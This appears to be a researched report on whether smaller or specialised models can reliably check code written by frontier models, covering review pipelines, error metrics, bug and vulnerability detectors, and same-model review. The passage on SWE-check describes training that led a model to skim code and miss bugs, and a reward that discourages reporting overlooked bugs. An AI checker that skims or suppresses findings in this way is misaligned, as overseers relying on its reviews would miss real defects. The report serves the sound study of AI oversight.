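# Can smaller specialised models reliably check code written by frontier models?

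## How one model checks code written by another

Code review means examining a proposed change to a program before adding it to the version people use. For most of the history of software, the author's colleagues did this. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists the purposes of review as defect detection, security, agreement on design, the spread of knowledge through a team, and accountability. The dispute over AI reviewers is mostly about defect detection and security.

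*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) observes that review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could produce it. AI models now write code faster than engineers can read it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found that changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, that each change was about twice as long, and that a smaller share was reviewed within a day.

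Companies have responded by having models do much of the reading too. In this report, the writer is the model that produced the code, and the checker is the model that reviews it. The checker receives a patch, a proposed change to existing code that is usually shown as the lines added and removed. It can accept the patch, reject it, flag particular problems or abstain. An obvious way to save money is to use a weak checker, one from a smaller, cheaper or earlier tier than the writer. People disagree about whether a weak checker can review code reliably.

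### From the writer to the merge

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents one patch as typical of its test set, and this patch shows what each step of review can detect. The task came from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Its `isnull` option should be either true or false, and the issue (the written request given to the coding agent) was about rejecting any other value. The agent added a guard that rejects anything not in the pair `(True, False)`, and a test for it. The patch edits the right place and looks finished, but it still accepts the integer 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. A defect of this kind, where the code lacks behaviour it should have, is called an omission.

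A linter, which scans source text for untidy or suspicious constructions, would pass this patch because each line is ordinary Python. Static analysis doesn't run the code either, but it traces names and types through the program and can establish, for instance, that a function uses an undefined variable. It can't check the guard against the request, because it has no access to the request. Tests run the code, so they are the first step that could expose the fault, but only if one of them tries the integer 1. The agent overlooked that case when it wrote the guard, so it will probably overlook it in its own test too. The patch failed the project's official test for the issue, which Guo and colleagues had withheld from the agent.

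The checker runs next and is the first automatic step that can compare the code with a statement of intent in ordinary language. Meta divides the work the same way. Adams and colleagues explain that static checks there use metadata, file paths and thresholds and cannot determine what a change does, so a language model reads the change itself. The model may accept a patch only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a category on a safe list, such as the removal of dead code.

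How much a checker can find depends on its harness, the software that chooses what the model sees, gives it tools and filters its output. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* describes a flaw that could not be seen in the changed lines alone. A web panel fetched data every time it redrew, but the specification, a separate planning file stating what the code should do, required the panel to store the data because the service behind it allowed only 50 requests a second. The checker caught the flaw only because its harness included that file. Even with wider access, checkers can miss flaws. The network company Cloudflare runs AI review across more than 5,000 repositories, and its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the company's checkers regularly struggle with the reasons behind a system's design, effects on other systems, and bugs that depend on exact timing.

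A patch that passes the checker may still face other checks before it reaches users. On the Claude Code team, as Wang describes it, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security flaws. The patch can't be merged into the main program until every finding is resolved. A classifier decides, based on the patch's risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The automatic checks then run again on the latest version of the program, employees use the new code before customers do, and engineers can switch it off or undo it.

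Between June and September 2026 the team's merged patches more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. Both results are for the whole pipeline, so they can't be used to determine how many defects the checker caught. Meta's figures don't isolate the reviewer's effect either. Patches on its automatic path were reversed a third as often as other patches and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often, but the path admits mainly patches that an earlier model scored as low-risk, and those would have done better than average under any reviewer.

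### What "weaker" can mean

People call one model weaker than another on four different grounds, which do not always agree.

The oldest measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Guo and colleagues tested checkers ranging from Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 235 billion. They give no figure for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI has not published one. Most of the models that companies use can't be measured this way for the same reason.

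Price is easier to look up. In September 2026 OpenAI charged 100 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna, a model of the same generation. Per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Astra cost $10 for input and $50 for output, while Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna …*. But price is only a rough guide to skill. Claude Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.1 on Willison's list, yet it scored 45.5% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

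A checker can also come from an earlier generation. Cloudflare's system switches from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 when a provider is overloaded. Older models are not always cheaper. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, cost ten times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, its successor a year later.

Finally, the same model can work with a smaller thinking budget, meaning fewer tokens of reasoning before it answers. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) gave that model the same drawing task at several settings. The lowest setting took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, and the highest took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents. At Astra's price, 3.4 cents buys fewer than 700 tokens of output. So a company with a fixed sum for each review may be choosing between a small model that reasons at length and a large one that hardly reasons.

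Guo and colleagues use "weak" to describe a checker's tier and role, not a measured lack of ability. This is sensible because the experiments are meant to measure how well a checker reviews code.

Specialisation is separate from all four. A specialised checker has had extra training to find bugs or security flaws, whereas a general small model has had the usual broad training and is instructed to look for bugs. Cloudflare's "security reviewer" is a general model in this sense, because its narrow focus comes from its prompt, which is part of the harness. A specialised checker doesn't have to be small. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI trained as part of its leading coding models.

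Cost explains the interest in weak checkers. Cloudflare uses its most expensive models only to coordinate and judge, gives most of the bug-hunting to a middle tier and leaves documentation to a cheap model. Its average review cost $1.19 in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average of $15 to $25 for the company's own, deeper reviews. Reviewing 30,000 patches a day once each would cost about $36,000 a day at Cloudflare's rate and $450,000 to $750,000 at Anthropic's.

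### Why checking looks easier than writing

The hope that weaker models can check stronger ones comes from the fact that, for many problems, confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it. Factoring is the standard example. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow, and a laptop can verify in an instant factors that a data centre spent months finding.

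Trębacz and colleagues argue that producing a correct change to code often requires a broad search, while refuting a proposed one usually takes only a few well-aimed guesses and tests. This is plausible for many bugs. For example, if a patch divides by the length of a list, a checker only needs to try an empty list.

However, the analogy with factoring is weaker than it looks. The specification for factoring is complete, since the product must simply equal the given number, but a patch is usually specified by a paragraph of English that leaves cases out. Multiplying the factors also shows whether the answer is right or wrong, but running code can only show that a patch is defective. A single failing input can be enough for that, while passing inputs show only that the patch works on those inputs. Guo and colleagues found this with tests that a model generated for each patch. A failure was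 fairly good grounds for rejecting the patch, but one pass could not establish that it was correct.

Omissions are even harder to catch. To notice that the Django guard lets the integer 1 through, a checker must work out which values the guard should refuse and also know a quirk of Python, which repeats much of the writer's work. Some software, like factoring, is easier to check than to produce. With proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, the producer supplies a formal proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and a simple program verifies the proof. Few everyday patches come with such a proof. Whether checking is easier than writing therefore depends on the defect and on what the checker has to work with, and only measurement can show how often a weak checker succeeds.

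### Measuring a checker

A checker's catch rate is the share of defective patches it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct patches it rejects. Its precision is the share of its rejections that point to a real defect. A checker can also abstain, which means it answers that it cannot decide.

Suppose a writer produces 100 patches, of which 30 are defective, and the checker decides as follows.

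| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Correct | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The checker catches 21 of the 30 defective patches, a catch rate of 0.70, and flags 7 of the 70 good ones, a false alarm rate of 0.10. Of the 28 patches it flags, 21 are defective, so its precision is 0.75. Review lowers the share of defective patches from 30% to 12.5% (9 of the 72 accepted), but someone must reinstate or rewrite the 7 good patches it wrongly rejected.

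Neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A checker that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. One that decided by coin toss would catch half the defects, but 30% of the patches it accepted would be defective, the same share as before review.

Precision can mislead in a different way, because it depends on the writer as well as the checker. If the same checker reviews 1,000 patches from a better writer, and only 50 are defective, it catches 35 and raises 95 false alarms. Precision drops from 0.75 to 0.27, although the checker has not changed. Engineers who find that roughly three in four alarms are false may well stop reading them.

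Guo and colleagues keep abstentions in the denominators, so a defective patch counts as missed if the checker abstains on it. They also report coverage, the share of patches the checker decides, and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. The two figures belong together because a checker can achieve low risk by deciding only easy cases.

Papers use different names for these rates. Guo and colleagues call the false alarm rate "over-rejection", and Trębacz and colleagues call the catch rate "recall". Other researchers treat a correct patch as the positive case, so they use "recall" for the share of correct patches that the checker accepts and "true negative rate" for the catch rate. Companies often count comments instead of patches. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure reflects precision, and overstates it if engineers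 ignore some bad comments without marking them. It is not a false alarm rate, and it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

### How researchers know which patches are defective

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which patches are defective. Researchers have three main ways to determine this, and each biases the result.

Researchers can test a checker by planting bugs in correct code. Guo and colleagues took correct patches and deleted one necessary piece from each, such as an import or a branch that handles one case. The experimenter then knows exactly what is wrong and can vary the kind of defect. But planted bugs reflect the experimenter's idea of a bug, while a frontier model's own mistakes tend to be in code that looks complete. A checker that finds a clean deletion may miss those mistakes.

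Researchers can instead collect real bugs that were discovered later, when someone fixed the code, reverted it or left a review comment that the author confirmed. These collections include only bugs that somebody noticed, so subtle bugs are under-represented and the catch rate is inflated. If a checker finds a bug that nobody had noticed, the finding may be counted as a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues scored OpenAI's reviewer on problems that an earlier model had raised and people had confirmed, and they acknowledge that this set cannot be used to tell whether a new finding is correct.

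Researchers can also label attempts by running hidden tests, which neither the writer nor the checker sees. In Guo and colleagues' main set of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, which predates the current GPT-6 generation, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of those failures were omissions. These labels have the advantage of coming from running the code rather than from anyone's opinion. However, tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of, so some defective patches pass and count as correct, and a test that requires a detail the issue never mentioned will fail a sound patch. Sets of this kind can also contain a far higher share of failures than ordinary work does. About two thirds of these attempts failed, so a checker's precision on them would look much better than its precision on a team's daily output.

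Researchers and companies hold three views on how to choose a checker. Some think finding bugs is a narrow enough skill that a small, cheap model can learn it with extra training. Others think the checker should be as strong as the model that wrote the code, because only a frontier model can notice the mistakes left in a frontier model's code. A third group, including Guo and colleagues, thinks the checker's size matters less than the evidence it is given, especially the results of running the code.

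## The case that small specialised checkers are good enough

Supporters of small checkers argue that a reviewer needs only a fraction of a frontier model's abilities, because it has to recognise mistakes but doesn't have to write the program or plan the project. A small model can learn to do this from version histories, which contain many thousands of past mistakes and programmers' corrections. Supporters also point to cost, since a checker that costs almost nothing can read every file and patch, several times if necessary, while a company has to choose which code to check with an expensive one.

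### A checker trained on bugs that people later fixed

In April 2026 Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent and the Windsurf code editor, released a preview of SWE-check, a bug detector it had trained with Applied Compute. SWE-check reads the patch a programmer is working on and lists the bugs the patch probably introduces, with a proposed fix for each. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff first tried existing models in the same harness. The frontier models that were accurate enough were too slow and expensive to run on demand, so the companies trained an open-source model for this one job.

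Each training example pairs a past change with the bugs that someone later traced to it and fixed. One example comes from goose, an open-source AI agent. The flawed change locked a list of extensions, so that no other part of the program could use it, and held the lock while looping through the list. For each extension, the loop called a function that might try to take the same lock. When it did, the function and the loop waited for each other, and the program hung. The later fix copied the names and released the lock before starting the loop. During training, the model received the repository as it stood at the flawed change and had to report the bug without seeing the fix.

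Feng and colleagues trained SWE-check with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a numerical reward strengthens behaviour that scores well. They gave the model the same tools in training as it would have in Windsurf, and revised the set-up after staff had tried each version. Staff complained that one version kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The model had no quick way to do that, so the companies added tools for tracing definitions to both the editor and the training sandbox, then trained it again. SWE-check's skill therefore depends partly on the tools in its harness.

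The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only when precision and the catch rate are both high. On held-out examples from the same collection as the training data, training closed SWE-check's 0.09 gap to Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026. On bugs from Cognition's own codebase, which the companies had kept out of training entirely, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29. SWE-check was also about ten times faster than the frontier models.

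A specialised checker matched a frontier model on the kinds of bug it had trained on. On unfamiliar code, training closed about 40% of the gap, so some of the skill carried over, but the remaining gap was large. Since F1 can't exceed 1, SWE-check scored at most 0.71 on Cognition's code, even if Opus 4.6 scored perfectly.

### How the reward weighs missed bugs against false alarms

SWE-check's reward had to discourage false alarms as well as missed bugs. Let P be precision and R be recall, which here is the catch rate counted by bug instead of by patch. The F-beta score combines them:

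F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1, which weights precision and recall equally, while β = 0.5 gives precision more weight. A checker with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 has an F1 of 0.53, as does one with those figures swapped, but the first has an F_0.5 of 0.67 and the second 0.44. Early versions of SWE-check trained with β = 1 flagged many harmless changes, so Feng and colleagues switched to 0.5.

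That left a technical problem, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, but the companies wanted to raise the F-beta score calculated from average precision and average recall over all attempts. Averaging the F-beta scores of individual attempts gives a different number. Suppose one attempt has precision 1 and recall 0.2, and another has precision 0.2 and recall 1. Their F_0.5 scores are 0.56 and 0.24, which average 0.40. But their average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which gives an F_0.5 score of 0.6.

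A reward that is a plain weighted sum of P and R avoids this, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced F_β with a linear approximation around the model's starting point. The weights are the slopes of F_β, which measure how fast it rises when P or R rises alone:

slope in P = (1 + β²)R² / (β²P + R)²

slope in R = (1 + β²)β²P² / (β²P + R)²

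Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling the whole reward would not change which behaviour scores best. Dividing the first slope by the second gives R² / (β²P²). The companies settled on a reward of ½P + R, so the ratio was one half. With β² = ¼, P² was therefore 8 times R², and precision at the start of training was about 2.8 times recall. That figure is an inference from the weights, which Feng and colleagues may have rounded. They do not publish the starting values.

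The inference would explain why a score chosen to favour precision produced a reward that gives recall twice the weight. If the untrained model was already cautious, finding more bugs was the quicker way to raise the score. For example, with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.20 (invented figures with about the right ratio), raising recall by 0.02 lifts F_0.5 by 0.016, while raising precision by the same amount lifts it by about half as much.

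If a patch has no known bugs, the reward is 1.5 when the model reports nothing, because precision and recall both count as 1, and 0 when it reports anything. This strongly discourages false alarms on sound code. But a correct report of a bug that people overlooked also earns 0, so training discourages the model from reporting such bugs.

A second, much shorter phase of training dealt with delay. Feng and colleagues measured how long staff waited for SWE-check before turning to something else, then subtracted a penalty from the model's reward that grew with the share of users who would have left by the time it answered. At first the model became faster with little loss of accuracy, then accuracy fell more noticeably, and the companies chose a stopping point between these two stages. They had also tried rewarding accuracy and speed together from the start, but this tended to produce a model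 that skimmed the code, answered quickly and missed real bugs.

### Small models trained to find security flaws

SWE-check looks for bugs of every kind, but most published research on small specialised checkers concerns security flaws. Early results in that research greatly overstated how well the checkers worked. BigVul, a widely used dataset, labelled every function as vulnerable if a security fix had changed it, although such fixes often alter harmless code nearby. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) cite a check that found only 25% of those labels correct. They also found that 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training examples.

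Ding's team built a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, which has no such copies and whose test functions are newer than its training functions. It has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, a mix closer to that of real software. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul and 0.03 on PrimeVul. The rarity of flaws explains part of the fall, but with 3% of functions vulnerable, a checker that flagged every function would score nearly 0.06. Larger models did not solve the problem at the time. When the team gave GPT-4 vulnerable functions alongside their repaired versions, it did no better than guessing.

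Later F1 scores on PrimeVul need careful reading because they depend on the share of test functions that are vulnerable. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.73 for its system ReasonVul, with a catch rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 40% and a precision of 66%. These figures are consistent only if half the test functions were vulnerable. If 3% were, as in the full collection, the same catch and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 6% and an F1 of about 0.11.

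Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *VulnLLM-R* that earlier small models had learned to match patterns in a program's text instead of working out what the program does. They started from Qwen2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on written reasoning from two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Each larger model tried every example eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest reasoning that reached the right answer. For examples where every attempt failed, they wrote hints about the type of weakness and had the models try again, which yielded about 30% more training data.

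The test functions came from existing collections in Python, C, C++ and Java, and a model had to detect a weakness and name its type correctly. VulnLLM-R beat its two teacher models and two commercial models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its F1 was about 0.72 on Python, between 0.60 and 0.74 on C and C++ depending on the experiment, and about 0.86 on Java, a language absent from its training. The Java programs came from Juliet, a set of artificial examples that also supplied some of the C and C++ training data, which makes the Java result less impressive. Nie and colleagues also removed PrimeVul functions that were mislabelled or impossible to judge without more context, so the test was easier than PrimeVul itself.

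A small checker can evidently learn something more general than a list of known flaws, depending on how its makers train it. The researchers trained a second version of VulnLLM-R to answer without reasoning first. It had a higher F1 than VulnLLM-R on the Python test as a whole, 0.80 against 0.72, but on types of weakness missing from the training data its F1 fell to 0.50, while VulnLLM-R's stayed at 0.72.

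Nie and colleagues then ran the models on five whole projects, giving them each function along with others that lead to it. On FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked 1,834 of 3,347 functions as vulnerable, too many to be useful to a reviewer. VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms of the models compared and found a similar number of flaws, though it missed some in the web server Nginx that depended on distant parts of the program.

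Newer frontier models have also raised many false alarms on this kind of test. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on VulnLLM-R's benchmark and found false alarm rates of 10% to 50%. A specialised model that fits on a single graphics processor had a rate of 9.7% and a precision of 0.90. These figures favour the small model, but they do not measure how many flaws it missed.

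A specialised checker can be smaller still. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes three models from the network company Cisco, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Each model receives a repository and a general description of one type of weakness, and can run up to 15 search and reading commands before naming the files that contain the flaw. On 500 tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.223. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 0.229 at its highest reasoning setting, and GLM-5.2, an open model 250 times larger than Cisco's, had 0.186. Before its specialised training, Cisco's model scored almost zero.

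Antares cost less than $0.002 per task. Vijay and colleagues put the cost of a comparable run on a frontier model at over $100 for the 500 tasks, or more than $0.20 each. Antares matched GPT-5.5, but both found only about 22% of the right files. Antares also had advantages that a checker of ordinary patches would lack, because every task contained a flaw and the model was given the type to look for.

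*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) presents CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The largest beat OpenAI's o1 and Google's Sec-Gemini at matching written reports of vulnerabilities to the right type of weakness, and the smallest improved from 50% to 81% at the same task. This is good evidence that training can give a small model specialist knowledge. But the task doesn't test code review, because somebody has already found the flaw and described it in English.

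### Reading everything

Cheap checkers do not need to match a frontier model on each function if they can check far more functions. This argument drew wide attention in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected partners, had found serious flaws in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small or cheap models could detect the same flaws. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities.

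One flaw had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. A network file-sharing function copied data from an incoming message into a space with at most 96 free bytes, without checking that the data would fit. Fort gave eight models this function, explained where the data came from and asked each model once for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. "Cheap" describes the group better than "small", since it included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total.

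The same models had mixed results on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. The code compares numbered pieces of network traffic by subtracting one number from another. When the numbers are about two billion apart, the result wraps round from positive to negative, and a carefully chosen number can pass two checks that should be mutually exclusive. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, explained the whole fault, and Kimi K2 explained most of it. The other six fell short, including Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called this code robust.

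These tests gave the models a lot of help. Someone had already picked the right function out of millions of lines of code, and the OpenBSD prompt suggested considering integer wraparound. Fort acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. Asking a model about vulnerabilities may also lead it to report one. When Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function, most of them still reported the flaw.

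The first kind of help, isolating the relevant code, matters less for reviewing patches than for searching old code, because a new bug is probably in the changed lines. Hints are harder to justify, because nobody can tell the checker of a new patch which arithmetic to examine.

In *System Over Model*, Fort then removed most of the help. The scanner, nano-analyzer, sends every source file to a cheap model, which writes a short security briefing on the file and then uses it to look for flaws. In further calls, the same model challenges each finding, and in a last call it decides whether to keep it. The model can search the repository for text but can't run code. Its prompts still contain examples of common memory errors, which hint at the types of flaw to look for but not where they are.

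Fort first ran the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, GPT-5.4-nano (then OpenAI's cheapest model) in two, and Qwen3 32B in one. Qwen3 had found it every time when given only the faulty function, so much of its earlier success came from isolating the code.

The full scan used GPT-5.4-nano on about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of FreeBSD. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own filter, but many were wrong. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the project's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Model calls for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the comparisons cost under $100 in total, excluding the later examination of the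 findings.

Fort compares the approach to having a thousand adequate detectives search everywhere, rather than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Which approach finds more flaws depends on how well the stronger model's files are chosen. Suppose a budget allows a strong model to read 5% of the files, where it finds 90% of the flaws, while a weak model can read all of them and finds 20%. If flaws are spread evenly, the strong model finds 4.5% of the total and the weak one 20%. But if the strong model can pick the 5% of files that hold half of the flaws, it finds 45%. Anthropic selects files in this way by having Claude rank them by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs.

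Small models are also cheap enough to run several times on the same code. GPT-5.4-nano cost 20 to 25 times less per token than Claude Opus 4.6. If it finds a flaw in two out of three readings on average, three readings will find it at least once 96% of the time, provided the misses are independent. Repetition doesn't help with flaws the model never recognises. When Fort tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE had already found in the encryption library OpenSSL, the scanner reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others were not found by any model.

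Coverage matters less in patch review than in a search of old code, because a company that can afford to have a frontier model read every patch gains no coverage by switching to a weaker one. At 30,000 patches a day, however, switching saves enough to pay for several readings of each patch, or for reading much more of the surrounding code.

Small models can also decide what a stronger checker reads first. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, searched more than 4,000 open-source projects this way. Programs that don't use a language model picked out suspicious functions, for example those resembling code that an earlier security fix had changed. A model with about 4 billion parameters ranked them, and people and stronger coding agents examined the highest-ranked ones. The search found 187 confirmed memory errors.

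The small model was poor at identifying vulnerable code by itself. Given one vulnerable function and one harmless one, it scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also improved the search only modestly, ranking the faulty function among the first 25 for 16 of 75 known flaws, compared with about 11 for a random order of the same lists. De Wachter and colleagues found that most misses occurred earlier, when the ordinary programs had not picked out the function at all. Their result supports using a small model to order the work and something stronger to make the decisions.

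### Splitting a review into small tasks

Weak checkers often fail because they lose track of a long job, and a harness can shorten the job. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl reports a June 2026 test by SRLabs, a security consultancy whose clients often refuse to send source code to a cloud service. SRLabs used four models to review a financial web application and an online voting application. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, use fewer than 4 billion parameters at a time and ran on a laptop. For these two, a Claude model divided the review into six steps with exact files to read and searches to run. Claude saw file names and the application's structure but no source code.

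| Findings reported | Financial app, one prompt | Financial app, split review | Voting app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 28 | 54 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 12 | 17 | not run |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | not run | 49 | 34 |

Qwen3.6 reported more problems than Claude Opus 4.6 on both applications, and finished each in under 90 minutes. But these are raw counts, and Nohl warns that an equal number of findings does not mean equal ability. A model that reports more false problems would also rank higher. Splitting the review nearly doubled the counts of the two large models but raised Gemma 4's by 42%, so better harnesses do not necessarily close the gap between weak and strong checkers.

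Dividing the work also caused Qwen3.6 to miss that the financial application wrote customers' bank identifiers to a log, because one step covered the file and another covered logging. On the voting application, it found that anyone could read ballot results without signing in, but rated this a minor problem, while GLM-5 rated it critical. Still, the models complemented one another. Of the 53 categories of problem they reported across both applications, only two were reported by all four models. Nohl recommends adding a small model as a second opinion.

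### The sellers' interest and unfamiliar code

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that profit from it. Cognition offers SWE-check in its own editor, and SRLabs sells security reviews. AISLE cites CyberPal 2.0 and Fort's tests in *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, a page that ends by offering readers an audit of their code. Frontier developers have the opposite interest, since they sell the expensive models. Fort did publish the models' full answers and the scanner, so others can check the work. De Wachter and colleagues, who also work for security companies, list several independent repetitions of Fort's test. In one, open models on a single consumer graphics card found the target bug but reported it among many false alarms, until the experimenters added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code.

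The sellers themselves report the drop in skill on unfamiliar code, so commercial interest can't explain it. SWE-check had a gap of 0.29, and Vijay and colleagues found that Antares did best on small repositories, with an F1 of 0.83 on those under 100 kilobytes. GPT-5.5 overtook it on repositories above 10 megabytes, which supplied 223 of the 500 tasks. Fifteen commands are enough to search a small program thoroughly, but in a large one the model has to infer from the program's structure where to look.

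Feng and colleagues expect more varied training data to narrow their gap further. A company could also train a checker on its own past bugs to make it familiar with the company's code. This would work best where the code and its authors change slowly. A team that adopts a new frontier model every few months starts with no record of that model's mistakes, and it can't train a checker on them until someone has found and fixed enough of them.

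## The case that the checker should be as strong as the writer

A company that adopts a new frontier model as its writer can use it as the checker too, without waiting for a record of the model's mistakes. Supporters of this arrangement argue that reviewing code takes the same understanding as writing it. A checker that couldn't write the Django guard correctly, for example, is unlikely to notice what is wrong with it.

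A reviewer, however, doesn't need to repeat the writer's long search for a solution. To save money, supporters would therefore have the strong model think less when it reviews rather than switch to a weaker model. If a model uses 200,000 tokens to write a patch and only 20,000 to review it, the review adds about a tenth to the cost of the patch.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's Codex writer and its reviewer are the same underlying model doing different tasks, according to Trębacz and colleagues. In October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 patches a day from outside the company, and by December it was reviewing every patch at OpenAI.

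Most earlier attempts at automatic review showed the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Extra training in code review improved the results further. Trębacz and colleagues report the combined effect of repository access and code execution, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The gain came without a stronger model, which supports the view that evidence matters more than size.

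The reviewer comments on 36% of the patches that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on patches written by people. OpenAI's team concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code. The seven-point difference could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging that code, or that people care less about improving a patch they didn't write. Either way, a change is weak evidence that the comment identified a real bug. Authors often have Codex make the change, so accepting a doubtful comment takes them little effort. None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

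To find out how much thinking a reviewer needs, OpenAI's team collected problems in the company's own code that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. They then counted how many of these GPT-5.1-Codex found again with different thinking budgets. With a small fraction of the tokens the writer used, it found a large share of the serious problems, and a bigger budget mainly reduced false alarms. But it found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in people's code, and its catch rate on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. Cutting the reviewer's thinking would therefore reduce the catch rate more at a company whose code comes mostly from AI.

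The test set probably makes the reviewer look better than it is, because it leaves out any bug that both generations overlook. The study does show that a strong checker can manage with less thinking. But it had no weaker model for comparison, so it doesn't show that this is a better way to save money than using a small model.

### Claude reviewing Claude

Anthropic also has its own models review each other's work. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer on the Claude Code team are all Claude, and that Anthropic's account of the process mentions no other model. Wang's outline of the steps a patch goes through doesn't give a model tier for any of these roles, so some of the agents may be weaker than the writer.

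Before the author submits a patch, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the changes without seeing the conversation that produced them. After submission, according to Anthropic's documentation, parallel agents each look for a different class of problem, and a verification step checks each suspected bug against what the code actually does. Voting on the findings reduces false alarms, but it can't raise the catch rate, because the voters consider only findings that have already been reported. Voting also works best when the voters make different mistakes. If three voters each uphold 20% of false findings, a majority upholds about 10% when their mistakes are independent, but the full 20% when all three are wrong about the same findings.

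The version that Anthropic sells scales the review to the patch, as supporters of strong checkers recommend. Large or complex patches get more agents and a deeper reading, while trivial ones get a light pass. Anthropic reports that its reviewer finds problems in 84% of the company's patches of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per patch. For patches under 50 lines, the figures are 31% and 0.5. The share of patches that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. One of these comments was about a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from signing in to a live service. Seeing this required knowledge of how the rest of the service worked, so it illustrates the argument for strong checkers well. But Anthropic chose the example, and nobody reports giving a weaker model the same patch.

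A strong checker can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one patch went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the patch. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns every past incident into a test case, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the reviewer's score on these cases rises. The same test cases could show whether a cheaper Claude model would do as well on the team's code.

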